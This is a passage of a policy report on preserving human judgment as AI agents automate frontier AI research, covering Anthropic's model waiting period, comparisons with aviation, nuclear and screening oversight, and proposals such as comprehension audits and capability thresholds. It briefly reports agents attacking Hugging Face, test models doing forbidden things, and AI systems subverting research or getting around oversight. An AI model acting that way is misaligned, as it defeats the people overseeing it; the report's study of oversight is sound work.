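Safety, alignment and security research is exempt, so Anthropic can use the new model for it immediately. The exemption is sensible because the wait would achieve much less if nobody could study the new model in the meantime, and the model may also be the best available tool for finding security flaws. But it is hard to define which research should be exempt. Suppose that on the third day a researcher asks the new model to look for anything in the training recipe that might distort its behaviour, and the model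 finds the duplicated mathematics texts. That is arguably safety research, but removing the duplicates might also make the next model more capable. Anthropic has to decide whether such work is exempt, as well as which models advance the frontier.

The waiting period gives people time to exercise judgment but doesn't require them to. Two researchers could spend the 14 days tracing how the new model came to behave as it does, and then advise against using it. They could also spend the time on something else. Either way, the model could be used in the research on the fifteenth day. A human gate would keep the model out until somebody approved it.

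The rule also comes rather late for many kinds of review. It applies to a finished model, but people have to read an experiment's code and question its results before the conclusions go into that model. Anthropic could add human judgment to the wait by requiring a comprehension audit of the training recipe before the 14 days are up. The audit would take some of its researchers' time but wouldn't have to extend the wait.

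### The share price that day

Investors didn't seem to mind that Anthropic delayed training its latest model. Its shares rose 15.9% on 30 November to close at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This could mean that the market rewarded the company for being careful, which would strongly support the self-interest view.

But index funds probably bought a lot of shares that day regardless of the essay. Tech Trenches notes that MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading. Funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares. The Straits Times reported a price of $98.85 early in the day, so slightly more than half of the rise came later. That timing is consistent with funds buying towards the close, though investors might also have been slow to react to the essay.

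The delay wasn't entirely new information, since the prospectus had disclosed it five weeks earlier. The shares had also been trading for less than two weeks and were volatile. They had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before.

Even if the essay did raise the price, investors may have been responding to the prospect that Amodei's proposed laws would hold back smaller competitors, or to the delay as a sign that Anthropic felt comfortably ahead, rather than rewarding care. At most, the price is evidence that a six-week delay didn't frighten investors enough to outweigh everything else that happened that day.

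### Why some restraints held

Incidents seem to have made developers more willing to slow down. OpenAI's pauses and its pledge on evaluators all came within three months of its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic says no incident caused its delay, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all reported since July that models under test had done things their developers hadn't planned or had forbidden. These reports made caution easier to defend to staff and customers. But the agreements that followed only nine weeks after Altman's pledge were still narrower than what he had promised.

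Public promises have restrained developers less than one might hope. Anthropic's pledge to pause was public for more than two years before the company dropped it, yet the company also held back Mythos, a costly decision that no such pledge seems to have required. Still, critics could compare Altman's specific phrase "employee-like access" with OpenAI's contracts, and they would have had much less to complain about if he had promised only to work more closely with outsiders.

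How much a comfortable lead matters is less clear. By Amodei's account, Anthropic was several months ahead when it held Mythos back. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks calls to slow down came easily in September because Anthropic and OpenAI were so far ahead. But by late November Amodei was describing a much closer race, and Anthropic still delayed its next model by six weeks. Either he felt safer than he sounded, or a developer can accept a delay that long without much of a lead.

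A company can sometimes hold back without its rivals doing the same. OpenAI paused without a joint agreement, and Anthropic delayed its training without waiting for anyone else. Access for evaluators is the clearest case of one company copying another, and it is good evidence for Amodei's claim that competition can spread responsible practices. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise of access within a day but took two months to match the access itself, and critics and OpenAI still disagree about how much access evaluators have.

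The length of the commitment may matter more than any of this. Developers have been more willing to accept a burden they can limit than one that might keep growing. OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks, Anthropic's planned delay is six weeks, and each company could decide when to start again. The promise that Anthropic dropped would have required it to stop for as long as its safeguards were inadequate, which might have been years. The evaluators were supposed to be permanent, but Apollo got four months.

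If that is right, judgment steps are less likely to survive competition. A developer has to keep reading its agents' code as the agents get faster, not just for six weeks, and nobody outside will give it credit each time. In this respect, careful review looks more like the promises that developers weakened than the pauses they carried out.

These are only a handful of decisions, made by two companies in about twenty months. They aren't independent, because OpenAI copied Anthropic's pledge and both companies were reacting to the same incidents. Developers also choose which restraints to announce, so we may never hear about the ones they abandoned. With so few cases, we can't separate the effect of an incident from that of a lead over competitors or a short deadline.

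These cases show that competition doesn't prevent every restraint that sets a developer back, unless OpenAI and Anthropic have both greatly exaggerated how much theirs set them back. They also show that a public promise doesn't by itself make a developer keep a restraint that has become inconvenient. Anthropic will have to decide in January whether its next model is ready for pretraining. The waiting period will face a harder test when Anthropic has a new model that it can't yet use for capability research and a rival has just released a better one.

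## Costly human steps in other competitive industries

Frontier AI developers have only a short record of costly restraint, but other industries have paid for human judgment for decades. Airline pilots practise flying by hand, nuclear reactor operators take regular exams, two radiologists read the same mammogram, and engineers check aircraft designs on the government's behalf. Each of these steps takes time or money that somebody would like to save.

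### Flying by hand

On most flights, pilots fly by hand only during takeoff and landing, according to *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance for airlines from the US Federal Aviation Administration. Analyses of accidents, incidents and routine operations have identified fading manual skills as a potential weakness. The guidance doesn't give a figure for how much skill pilots lose, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of its size.

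Accident and incident reports link a pattern of pilots' errors in unusual situations to weak cognitive skills, such as the ability to assess a situation and decide what to do. Judging an experiment also depends mainly on these skills, so flying is a closer comparison with AI research than it might seem.

Most of the FAA's guidance is voluntary. The agency wants airlines to encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and sometimes an entire flight, when the captain judges conditions suitable. It advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. But federal training rules require pilots to practise certain manoeuvres by hand, including slow flight, recovery from a bounced landing and flying without reliable airspeed readings.

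Practice on an ordinary flight costs an airline very little because the pilots are already on board and the plane lands at about the same time. It mainly takes up the crew's attention, so the FAA tells captains to consider traffic, weather and fatigue first. Simulator sessions cost more because the airline pays for the equipment and for crew time that earns no fares. Passengers get much of the benefit, although the airline also has strong reasons of its own to avoid a crash.

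The pressure on manual flying comes largely from automation. Some airspace procedures need an autopilot's precision, and the FAA warns that airlines that require automation too often may weaken their pilots' skills. Informa Markets notes that the FAA had already issued a safety alert about manual flying in 2013 and updated it in 2017. Three documents in nine years suggest that airlines' self-interest hadn't solved the problem, though regulators revise their advice for many reasons.

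Even the compulsory exercises may not preserve the skill. The FAA concedes that many of them are so familiar and repetitive that they "may not measure the true underlying skill level" outside those exercises. It recommends unexpected tasks, such as a visual approach from 20 miles out without automatic thrust, steering cues on the display or help from air traffic control. An AI developer could make the same mistake by having researchers diagnose the same three broken training runs every year, because they could become very good at those three without being able to diagnose others.

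### Keeping a reactor licence

American nuclear operators face much stricter rules. Anyone who operates a power reactor needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), under conditions set out in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The licence covers one plant and lasts six years. To keep it active, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before returning to normal duties.

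Operators also have to requalify at least every two years, with a written examination and an annual operating test. Ordinary shifts give them little practice at emergencies, so under the standard programme they rehearse events such as a loss of coolant or electrical power every year, usually on a simulator. AI researchers whose agents nearly always work well similarly get little practice at handling failures.

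The minimum of 56 hours a quarter is about 11% of working time at 40 hours a week. It costs a plant almost nothing for operators who already work regular shifts, because somebody has to run the reactor. An AI developer would lose much more if its researchers had to spend those hours working without agents. That would reduce progress by about 6% in the model of research labour and compute that Tadepalli uses.

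A nuclear plant's owner pays to train its operators, and the people who live nearby share the benefit. The training continues mainly because operators can't do the job without a licence. A plant can't undercut another American plant by skipping the examinations, since the same rules bind both. Nuclear plants do compete with gas and solar power, but a plant that spends a day on training loses only that day's work. An AI developer that takes time for human judgment risks letting a rival build a better system that then designs the next one.

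The eCFR also allows plant owners to write, supervise and grade their operators' written examinations themselves, using the NRC's criteria. An owner could be tempted to make the examinations easy, but the NRC can give its own instead, and the plant must keep each operator's answers until the licence comes up for renewal. NRC inspectors also aim to observe requalification training and control-room work every quarter. In the operating test, people must show that they understand the necessary actions and can carry them out. These checks are much harder to fake than a signature, though they don't prove that operators would cope in a real emergency.

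The rules for nuclear reactors are now changing. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that some new reactors will need less site-specific operator licensing, for example if their core safety functions don't rely on people. The NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), a February presentation, says the agency is also revising its existing rules on operators' licences. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight, partly to remove outdated requirements. A legal requirement can outlast many commercial pressures, but only while a government wants to keep it.

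The exception for advanced reactors sets a sensible condition for removing the person, which is that the designer has to make the reactor safe even if nobody intervenes. An AI developer could apply the same test to a small experiment with a fixed compute budget and no internet access, because a mistake there does little damage. The developer couldn't easily apply the test to the training recipe for its next frontier model.

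### The second reader of a mammogram

Most organised breast-screening programmes in Europe have two radiologists read every mammogram, since one may see a cancer that the other misses. In Norway they work independently, and if either suspects cancer, they discuss whether to recall the woman for more tests. The second reading is like independently reproducing a research result, but it takes far less time.

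Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?*, found that the median reading in Norway took 25 seconds and the mean was 41. Allowing a full minute per reading to be safe, they estimated that all the readings in 2024 took 6.5 working years, or 9% of the time of the radiologists at the country's breast centres. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save half of that.

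The saving is fairly small and could easily disappear. If the AI caused doctors to recall 5.5% of women instead of 3.2%, the extra examinations would take 4.6 working years, more than the 3.3 that the AI had saved. A developer that replaces human reviewers with AI could have the same problem if the AI raises many false alarms that people have to investigate.

Screening programmes pay for the second reading of each mammogram, and the women whose cancers it catches get most of the benefit. The pressure to drop it comes from a shortage of breast radiologists rather than from competition between hospitals. Programmes have kept the second reading partly because of European guidelines and evidence that two readers find more cancers than one.

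In a trial called MASAI, Swedish researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI-supported group, the AI marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. About 90% of these mammograms went to a single radiologist, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That is roughly 1.1 human readings per woman instead of 2, consistent with the 44% reduction in reading workload that the trial found.

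The table combines the detection rates given in *Augmentation or erosion?* with the final results from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening catches, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it clears.

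| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI-supported group had 82 interval cancers and the other group had 93. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this as fewer missed cancers, but chance could easily explain the difference. The trial was mainly designed to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher with AI. It did so fairly narrowly, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher.

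This is still impressive evidence, because screening found more cancers with much less human reading and without more false alarms. But it doesn't show whether fewer women will die of breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm. MASAI also tested the risk scores and the marks on the images together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

MASAI justified removing the second radiologist from most readings, but not the first, because a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. That radiologist also saw the AI's marks, so the human check wasn't independent of the AI's. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes smaller experiments in which readers became much less accurate when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In MASAI, the benefits of using the AI evidently outweighed any such effect.

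The review found only one randomised trial of AI in open-ended diagnosis, which is more like deciding what an experiment means. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and those without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 92%. That result justifies further testing, but the trial did not measure outcomes for real patients. A developer whose model beats its researchers on a benchmark has this weaker kind of evidence, and would need evidence more like MASAI's to justify removing the researchers.

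### When a manufacturer checks its own aircraft

Before an airline can fly a new kind of aircraft in the United States, the FAA has to certify its design. The agency doesn't have enough engineers to do every check itself, so it delegates many of them to the manufacturer's own employees. They act on the FAA's behalf while the manufacturer pays their salaries. This saves public money and helps the manufacturer by speeding up certification, but passengers bear much of the risk if an employee gives in to pressure.

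Airbus put pressure on Boeing, its direct competitor, by launching the fuel-efficient A320neo in December 2010. Boeing responded the next year with the 737 MAX. Two of the new planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading.

The Democratic majority staff of the House transportation committee published the most detailed official inquiry into the 737 MAX in September 2020. They found that competition with Airbus had led Boeing to cut costs, protect the MAX's schedule and avoid slowing its production line. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per plane if pilots who already flew older 737s needed simulator training for the MAX. That gave Boeing a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor change.

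In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the responding employees who did delegated work perceived potential undue pressure. In Boeing's own simulator, a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and had described the result as catastrophic. Boeing didn't tell the FAA about this.

An international panel of aviation regulators had reached similar conclusions in October 2019. It found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who did work delegated by the FAA, and thought the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. But in January 2020, a committee appointed by the US transportation secretary concluded that the certification system was effective and that delegation should continue. These findings are compatible, because delegation could work well for most aircraft and still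 fail when a manufacturer is in a hurry.

In December 2020, Congress passed a law that kept delegation but tried to protect the employees who did the delegated work. It gave the FAA more control over who could do this work at a manufacturer and prohibited managers from interfering with these employees, but left them on the manufacturer's payroll.

### Self-interest, rules and replacement

None of these four steps clearly lasted on self-interest alone. Federal rules require some of the manual flying practice and all of the operator examinations. Guidelines and public programmes support the second reader, and the law requires aircraft certification. This doesn't refute the self-interest view, because nobody needs to regulate a step that companies reliably keep for their own benefit, so famous cases of regulated steps will tend to leave out those where self-interest was enough. We also don't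 know how much training airlines or power plants would provide without the rules.

Boeing is a harder case for the self-interest view. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX, and American airlines couldn't fly it again for about twenty months. Boeing lost billions of dollars, far more than it would have spent on a second sensor and a more careful check. In terms of the two-developer game, b was very large, but the people managing the schedule didn't act as if it were.

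The cases also suggest that a rule preserves judgment better when it specifies what a person must be able to do and lets an outsider watch them do it. Nuclear operators have to perform in front of an examiner, whereas Boeing could complete the required approvals without the FAA properly understanding MCAS. The NRC can test operators directly because it knows what a competent one should do, but the FAA depended on Boeing to explain what was new about the plane. Who employs the examiner doesn't fully explain the difference, since power companies can also test their own staff. An outside assessor at an AI developer would often have to rely on the developer's explanations, as the FAA did.

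The time a reviewer spends is a poor guide to whether the review is real. A radiologist who clears a mammogram in 25 seconds isn't necessarily rubber-stamping it, and screening programmes can check by counting the cancers that appear later and working out how many the readers missed. If AI developers had a comparable count of the flaws their reviewers missed, they could use it to judge whether a one-minute approval is adequate. Without that count, a long review still gives some reason for confidence.

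### Where the comparison with AI research fails

Reading a mammogram is nearly the same task today as it was in 2021, when the MASAI trial began. The researchers could therefore spend almost five years recruiting women, waiting for interval cancers and analysing the results, and still have an answer that doctors could use. AI developers replace their models every few months, so a five-year trial of an AI reviewer would end long after both the reviewer and the research it was checking had gone out of date.

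The most important decisions in AI research are also too rare for a trial like this. MASAI needed about 106,000 women, partly because only about one in 600 had an interval cancer. A developer makes enough small code changes to run a large trial of them. But it chooses the training recipe for a frontier model perhaps a few times a year, so it could never collect enough cases to learn whether removing people from that decision was safe.

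Plane crashes are impossible to hide, and interval cancers usually show up within two years. A flawed training recipe might only make a model slightly worse, or make it behave badly in untested situations, and the developer might never connect the behaviour with the recipe. Governments often strengthen rules after a disaster, as Congress did after the MAX crashes, so an industry whose failures stay hidden may go years without the pressure that sustained human steps elsewhere.

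Bodkin and colleagues also point out that examinations for nuclear operators test their understanding of engineered systems that rest on well-understood theory, whereas nobody can fully explain why a frontier model behaves as it does. Examiners would therefore have to ask less of AI researchers, such as explaining how an experiment worked and why its results support the conclusion. The NRC and the FAA also had decades to work out what competent people should know, while no established regulator has done this for AI research.

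Some of the differences make testing easier for AI developers. An airline can't sabotage a passenger flight to see whether the pilots notice, and doctors can't give a patient cancer to test a radiologist. A developer can run the planted-flaw tests that Pistillo and colleagues propose and repeat them whenever it adopts a new model, which would partly make up for how quickly old results go out of date.

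## What shared standards and law could require

By the end of 2026, the European Union and three American states had passed laws that cover frontier AI developers. None of these laws requires anyone to understand research that an AI system has produced. But some of them apply to a developer's internal research, so lawmakers could build on them to add such a requirement.

### What the law already requires

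Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do, notice when they themselves are trusting a system too much, and stop it. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't clearly specify how much these people have to understand. Article 14 also won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and it mainly covers listed uses such as hiring, education and policing, which don't include writing research code for an AI developer.

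The Act also excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. According to its preamble, a provider's duties also shouldn't apply to a model it uses only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could argue that this covers an unreleased model that writes the developer's research code. A regulator might reply that the research is essential to the next product.

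Once a developer releases a general-purpose model in the EU, it must keep technical documentation of the training methods, the key design choices and the reasons for them. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, including those that arise during development. In the mathematics example, the documentation might have to explain why the mathematics texts come at the end. But an agent could write that explanation, which wouldn't mention the duplicated texts if nobody had noticed them.

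California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies more directly to internal research. The largest frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally will get around their oversight. They must also give the state a summary of their assessments of these internal risks, normally every three months.

SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes under the law, so a promise made there has modest protection, though more than one made in a blog post. If a developer promised in its framework that someone would be able to explain every change to a frontier model's training recipe, it could be fined up to $1 million for breaking that promise. It could still remove the promise, but it would have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

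New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows the Californian law, but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028, the year in which OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher. An auditor could ask researchers to explain their work, but could also audit a company's written procedures without meeting any researchers.

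Bodkin and colleagues know of no published assurance regime for frontier AI that requires people to show they understand what they are building before development continues. Existing laws mostly require developers to describe their risks and safeguards. The proposals below would instead require a delay, a limit on capability, a test of understanding or the disclosure of particular facts.

### A legal waiting period

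In his November essay, Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that one would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The responsible agency could extend the wait. Anthropic's own experimental wait is only 14 days.

The formula for Anthropic's wait also works here. A 90-day wait sets a developer back by 15 days if a new model makes capability research 20% faster, and by 45 days if it makes that research twice as fast. If models could build their successors in a day, a 60-day wait would allow at most about six successors a year and a 90-day wait about four, compared with 24 under Anthropic's rule.

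These delays are much longer than any Anthropic has accepted on its own, but a law would impose them on its American rivals too. That would weaken a developer's main reason to shorten the wait, though each developer would still want its own model exempted.

Like Anthropic's wait, the legal one wouldn't require anyone to study the new model. But an agency with the power to extend the wait could keep the model out of research until the developer answered its questions, which could make the wait more like a human gate. How much judgment this added would depend on when the law allowed an extension and whether the agency had anyone who could assess the answers.

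A developer could also try to avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. Suppose the wait applies to any model that scores at least 10% better than its predecessor, and a developer trains a new one every month that scores 4% better. No model would trigger the wait, yet after a year the newest would score 60% better than the first. To prevent this, the law could set the 10% threshold relative to the last model that went through a wait.

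The other four principles would also apply to work inside the company. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that developers would have to assess risks before internal training and deployment as well as before release. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit models, and evaluators would work inside each developer. Regulators could block the training or use of a model whose safeguards didn't match its capabilities.

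### Capability thresholds

OpenAI would have developers stop at agreed levels of capability, instead of waiting for a set time, and show that they have adequate safeguards before going further. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed this on the same day Amodei published his essay. OpenAI also wants limits on how far AI can surpass people, and would raise those limits as safety techniques and human abilities improve.

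OpenAI would measure capability mainly by perplexity, alongside other tests. A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p<sub>i</sub> is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its score on a text of N tokens is

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p<sub>i</sub>

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November post by Pachocki, gives prediction scores, where lower is better, of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the company's latest models. If these use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to at least 45%. These small changes accompanied very large changes in what the models could do.

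Pachocki mainly argues that surprising new abilities have appeared as this score improved, and that the score will stay informative after today's benchmarks become too easy. The score also has an advantage over limits on compute, because a developer could make a far more capable model by using compute more efficiently, without using more chips. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who points out that much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from such efficiency gains.

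Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki acknowledging four weaknesses of perplexity as a measure. Developers use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. It misses improvements made after pretraining, including the step-by-step reasoning that has made models much more capable. And nobody knows the lowest achievable score, because no model could predict every word of a human-written text.

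Two developers that use the same text could still get different scores for equally good predictions. Suppose one model divides a passage into 250 tokens and another divides it into 200, and each has a total loss of 200. Their log-perplexities (loss per token) would be 0.8 and 1.0, a difference as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's latest models. A standard could fix this by requiring developers to divide the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, but the text would also have to stay secret so that nobody trained on it.

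Thresholds are hard to space because the lowest possible score is unknown. If it were 0.6, going from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove about a fifth of the avoidable loss, while going from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove half. A regulator that set thresholds at equal intervals might therefore allow a much bigger jump in capability at each step than at the one before.

The perplexity score's most serious weakness is probably that it misses what happens after pretraining. A developer could stop pretraining just short of the threshold, then make the model more capable through reinforcement learning without changing its score. Safety limits would therefore have to rely heavily on the other tests. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports similar doubts from Microsoft's AI chief, who says scores from different companies aren't directly comparable.

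Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to a developer that didn't. OpenAI was more specific about inspection in May 2023, when its *governance of superintelligence* suggested that developers might agree to limit how fast capabilities grow each year and that an international body could eventually inspect the most powerful systems.

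A developer might get past the first threshold without anyone understanding its training recipe, but the safeguards for a later threshold could include evidence that people understand how the developer made the model.

### A test of understanding

Bodkin and colleagues want to test people's understanding directly through comprehension audits. Each audit covers one contribution, such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change to the training recipe. Even if the contribution involves hundreds of agent runs, the people who directed the work and accepted its results have to answer for all of it.

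The auditors choose which contributions to examine, some at random and others because of warning signs such as unusually short reviews. They study the code, results and records before they tell the team. The team then gets too little notice to learn work it hadn't understood, and attends a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes that resembles a thesis defence. Its members can use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or come up with answers.

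They have to show that they deeply understand the design, the program's behaviour and the research process, and that they are quite familiar with the findings and how they were reached. They don't have to explain why the model behaves as it does beyond what the field already knows. Only one of them needs to be able to answer each important question. If the only person who understood an important system has left, people who build on it get about two months to learn how it works.

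In the mathematics example, an auditor might ask what the program does with the original texts after copying them. If no one knew, the team would probably fail. If someone knew about the duplicates and could explain why the team had kept them, the team could pass even if keeping them was a mistake. This is because the audit tests whether people were able to judge the work, and Bodkin and colleagues don't treat errors of scientific judgment as failures of understanding.

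A team can pass, pass on condition that it fixes a lesser gap by a deadline, or fail. After a failure, the developer can't release or internally use anything that depends on the contribution until the auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything, and the developer has to undo the affected releases. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions usually stay in place during an appeal. Individuals aren't disciplined for failing, because people who feared for their jobs would have more reason to hide what they didn't know.

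Auditors can't examine everything, so the system relies on sampling. If a share p of contributions would fail, the chance that one random audit misses the problem is 1 − p. The chance that n independent audits all miss it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, since 0.75^17 is about 0.008. The table gives the number of audits needed for different failure rates. The last row extends Bodkin and colleagues' calculation to rarer failures.

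| Share that would fail | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 audits | 9 audits | 17 audits |
| 10% | 7 audits | 22 audits | 44 audits |
| 5% | 14 audits | 45 audits | 90 audits |
| 1% | 69 audits | 230 audits | 459 audits |

Random sampling is therefore good at detecting a widespread loss of understanding but poor at finding a few serious gaps. A quarter with no failed audits should be only partly reassuring, because if one contribution in ten would fail, 17 random audits would still find no failures about 17% of the time.

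Auditors can find failures with far fewer audits if they know where to look. Suppose one team produces a tenth of all contributions and would fail half its audits, while nobody else would fail any. The overall failure rate is 5%, so it takes 90 random audits to be 99% sure of finding a failure, but only seven audits of that team. Auditors should also examine every new training recipe for a frontier model, since there are too few to sample and a mistake in one affects every model that inherits it.

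Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take two auditors about three months. It would take roughly 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the developer's, not counting the work of setting up access. A developer with 1,000 researchers would lose about 0.03% of their working hours. The researchers would spend much more time understanding their work before any audit, and a developer might otherwise save that time by letting agents work without anyone reading what they did.

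### What developers could disclose

A government could also require developers to report how they do research without requiring them to change it. Chan and colleagues propose metrics for this. They think companies could easily start by recording which high-stakes decisions involve AI, how researchers divide their time and what agents have permission to do. Counting the times an AI system subverted the research would take more work, and tracing past defects to find out why human and AI reviewers missed them would take even more.

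Some of these facts are commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments develop confidential reporting, possibly limited to industry-wide totals. They think good candidates are AI use in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the distribution of compute, and the share of research spending going to capital rather than labour. They don't list researchers' time, which could be the best indication of whether people still read what agents produce.

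Industry averages would do little to help one developer trust another. Suppose researchers at four companies each spend ten hours a week reviewing agents' work, and those at a fifth spend none. The average across the five companies is eight hours, which doesn't identify the company that does no review. A regulator that received each company's figures could publicly confirm whether every company had met an agreed minimum, while keeping the figures secret.

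Bodkin and colleagues object that these metrics don't show when automation has gone too far. A regulator might learn that review time had fallen by half and have no agreed reason to act. Chan and colleagues would reply that governments need such data to decide what to require, including whether to set minimum levels of human involvement. Disclosure would then be a first step, but it wouldn't protect human judgment while governments were deciding.

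### Compliance in form only

All four proposals risk producing paperwork instead of judgment. A developer could wait 90 days without studying the model, or cross a threshold with a safety case that nobody had read closely. If it had to report review hours, it could count the time a program was open on someone's screen.

A rule can be useful even if developers follow it only in form. A 90-day wait would slow a chain of models in which each builds the next, even if the researchers did nothing during the wait. A developer that stopped at a capability threshold would give everyone else more time to prepare. But these benefits come from slower development, and the developer's own researchers might learn nothing.

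Comprehension audits are harder to satisfy this way, because auditors can keep asking questions. They look for evidence that people understood the work when they approved it, and they can ignore rehearsed answers. Someone who had crammed might explain the purpose of the reordering program but struggle to say how the team tested it. An agent could produce a convincing decision record on the day of the approval, so auditors should give more weight to what people can explain than to the files.

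An audit also can't make anyone willing to say no. A researcher might understand every line of a program and approve it despite her doubts because the chips are available that night. To check for this, a regulator would need to test researchers' decisions as well, by planting flawed proposals and counting how many they reject, as Pistillo and colleagues suggest.

### Auditors who need the developer

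An outside auditor may depend on the developer for fees, access or models to use in its own research. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that this gives auditors an incentive not to report bad findings. The incentive is stronger because there are only a few frontier developers, so an auditor that loses one as a client has few others to work for.

If a quarter of contributions deserve to fail but auditors pass four in ten of those, they will fail only 15% of the contributions they check. They would then need 29 audits instead of 17 to be 99% sure of reporting at least one failure. More audits could make up for this leniency, but not if auditors were most lenient when a failure would delay an important release.

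The best reply is to stop developers from choosing their own auditors. Bodkin and colleagues favour mandatory audits on those terms, with a separate board to hear appeals and oversee the auditors. The people auditing a team would also change from time to time. A government could pay for this with a levy on all frontier developers, so that no auditor's income depended on pleasing one of them. It would still need enough qualified auditors, and finding them may be the harder problem.

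Independence matters less for rules that an inspector can check by looking at records. If a law bans a model from capability research for 60 days, an inspector mainly has to check whether the developer used it for that research. Measuring perplexity is also mostly a calculation, although OpenAI's published scores come from its own internal code. Judging safeguards takes much more judgment, so an auditor's independence would matter most when a developer wanted to cross a threshold.

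Developers don't pay government inspectors, but inspectors may need a developer's help to understand what it is doing, as the FAA needed Boeing's help with the 737 MAX. A developer would have even more influence over the figures that Chan and colleagues want it to report, because it collects them itself. A regulator would have to check some of them against raw logs.

### Developers outside the rule

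An American law wouldn't directly bind a developer in China, and it could help that developer compete by slowing its rivals. According to The Indian Express, Amodei argues that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restricting exports of advanced chips partly for this reason.

Whether an outsider catches up depends on how far behind it is and how much the rule slows everyone else. Suppose the regulated developers are six months ahead and both sides would otherwise move at the same speed. If human steps slow the regulated developers by 10%, they lose 1.2 months a year, so their lead lasts five years. If they instead lose 45 days to the waiting period for each of three models a year, their lead lasts about 16 months.

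Comprehension audits would probably shrink a lead much less than a long waiting period, unless many teams failed them. Disclosure would barely shrink it, though a leak could help rivals. Competition from a rival not bound by the rules is therefore a stronger reason for a government to avoid long mandatory delays than to avoid checking whether researchers understand their work.

A country can also regulate foreign developers that want to sell to its customers. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. But such rules give regulators little influence over a company that keeps its best model for its own research, and that model might be the most important one to inspect. An international agreement that set capability thresholds would need a way to test unreleased models. The United States and China have agreed to set up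 a hotline for AI incidents, which is a much smaller step than inspecting each other's developers.

The rules would also leave out some domestic developers. Amodei's proposals cover companies at or near the frontier, and Bodkin and colleagues would start with frontier developers. Small companies have fewer people to spare for audits and less ability to do harm. But a revenue threshold could miss a new company with little income and a very large supply of chips, so a threshold based on compute or capability would be safer.

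A frontier developer could also hide a project from its auditors. Bodkin and colleagues reply that frontier research needs so much compute that a company can hardly do it without tracking what its chips are doing. Their argument is convincing for large training runs, but much less so for the small experiments that shape them.

### When AI review gets better

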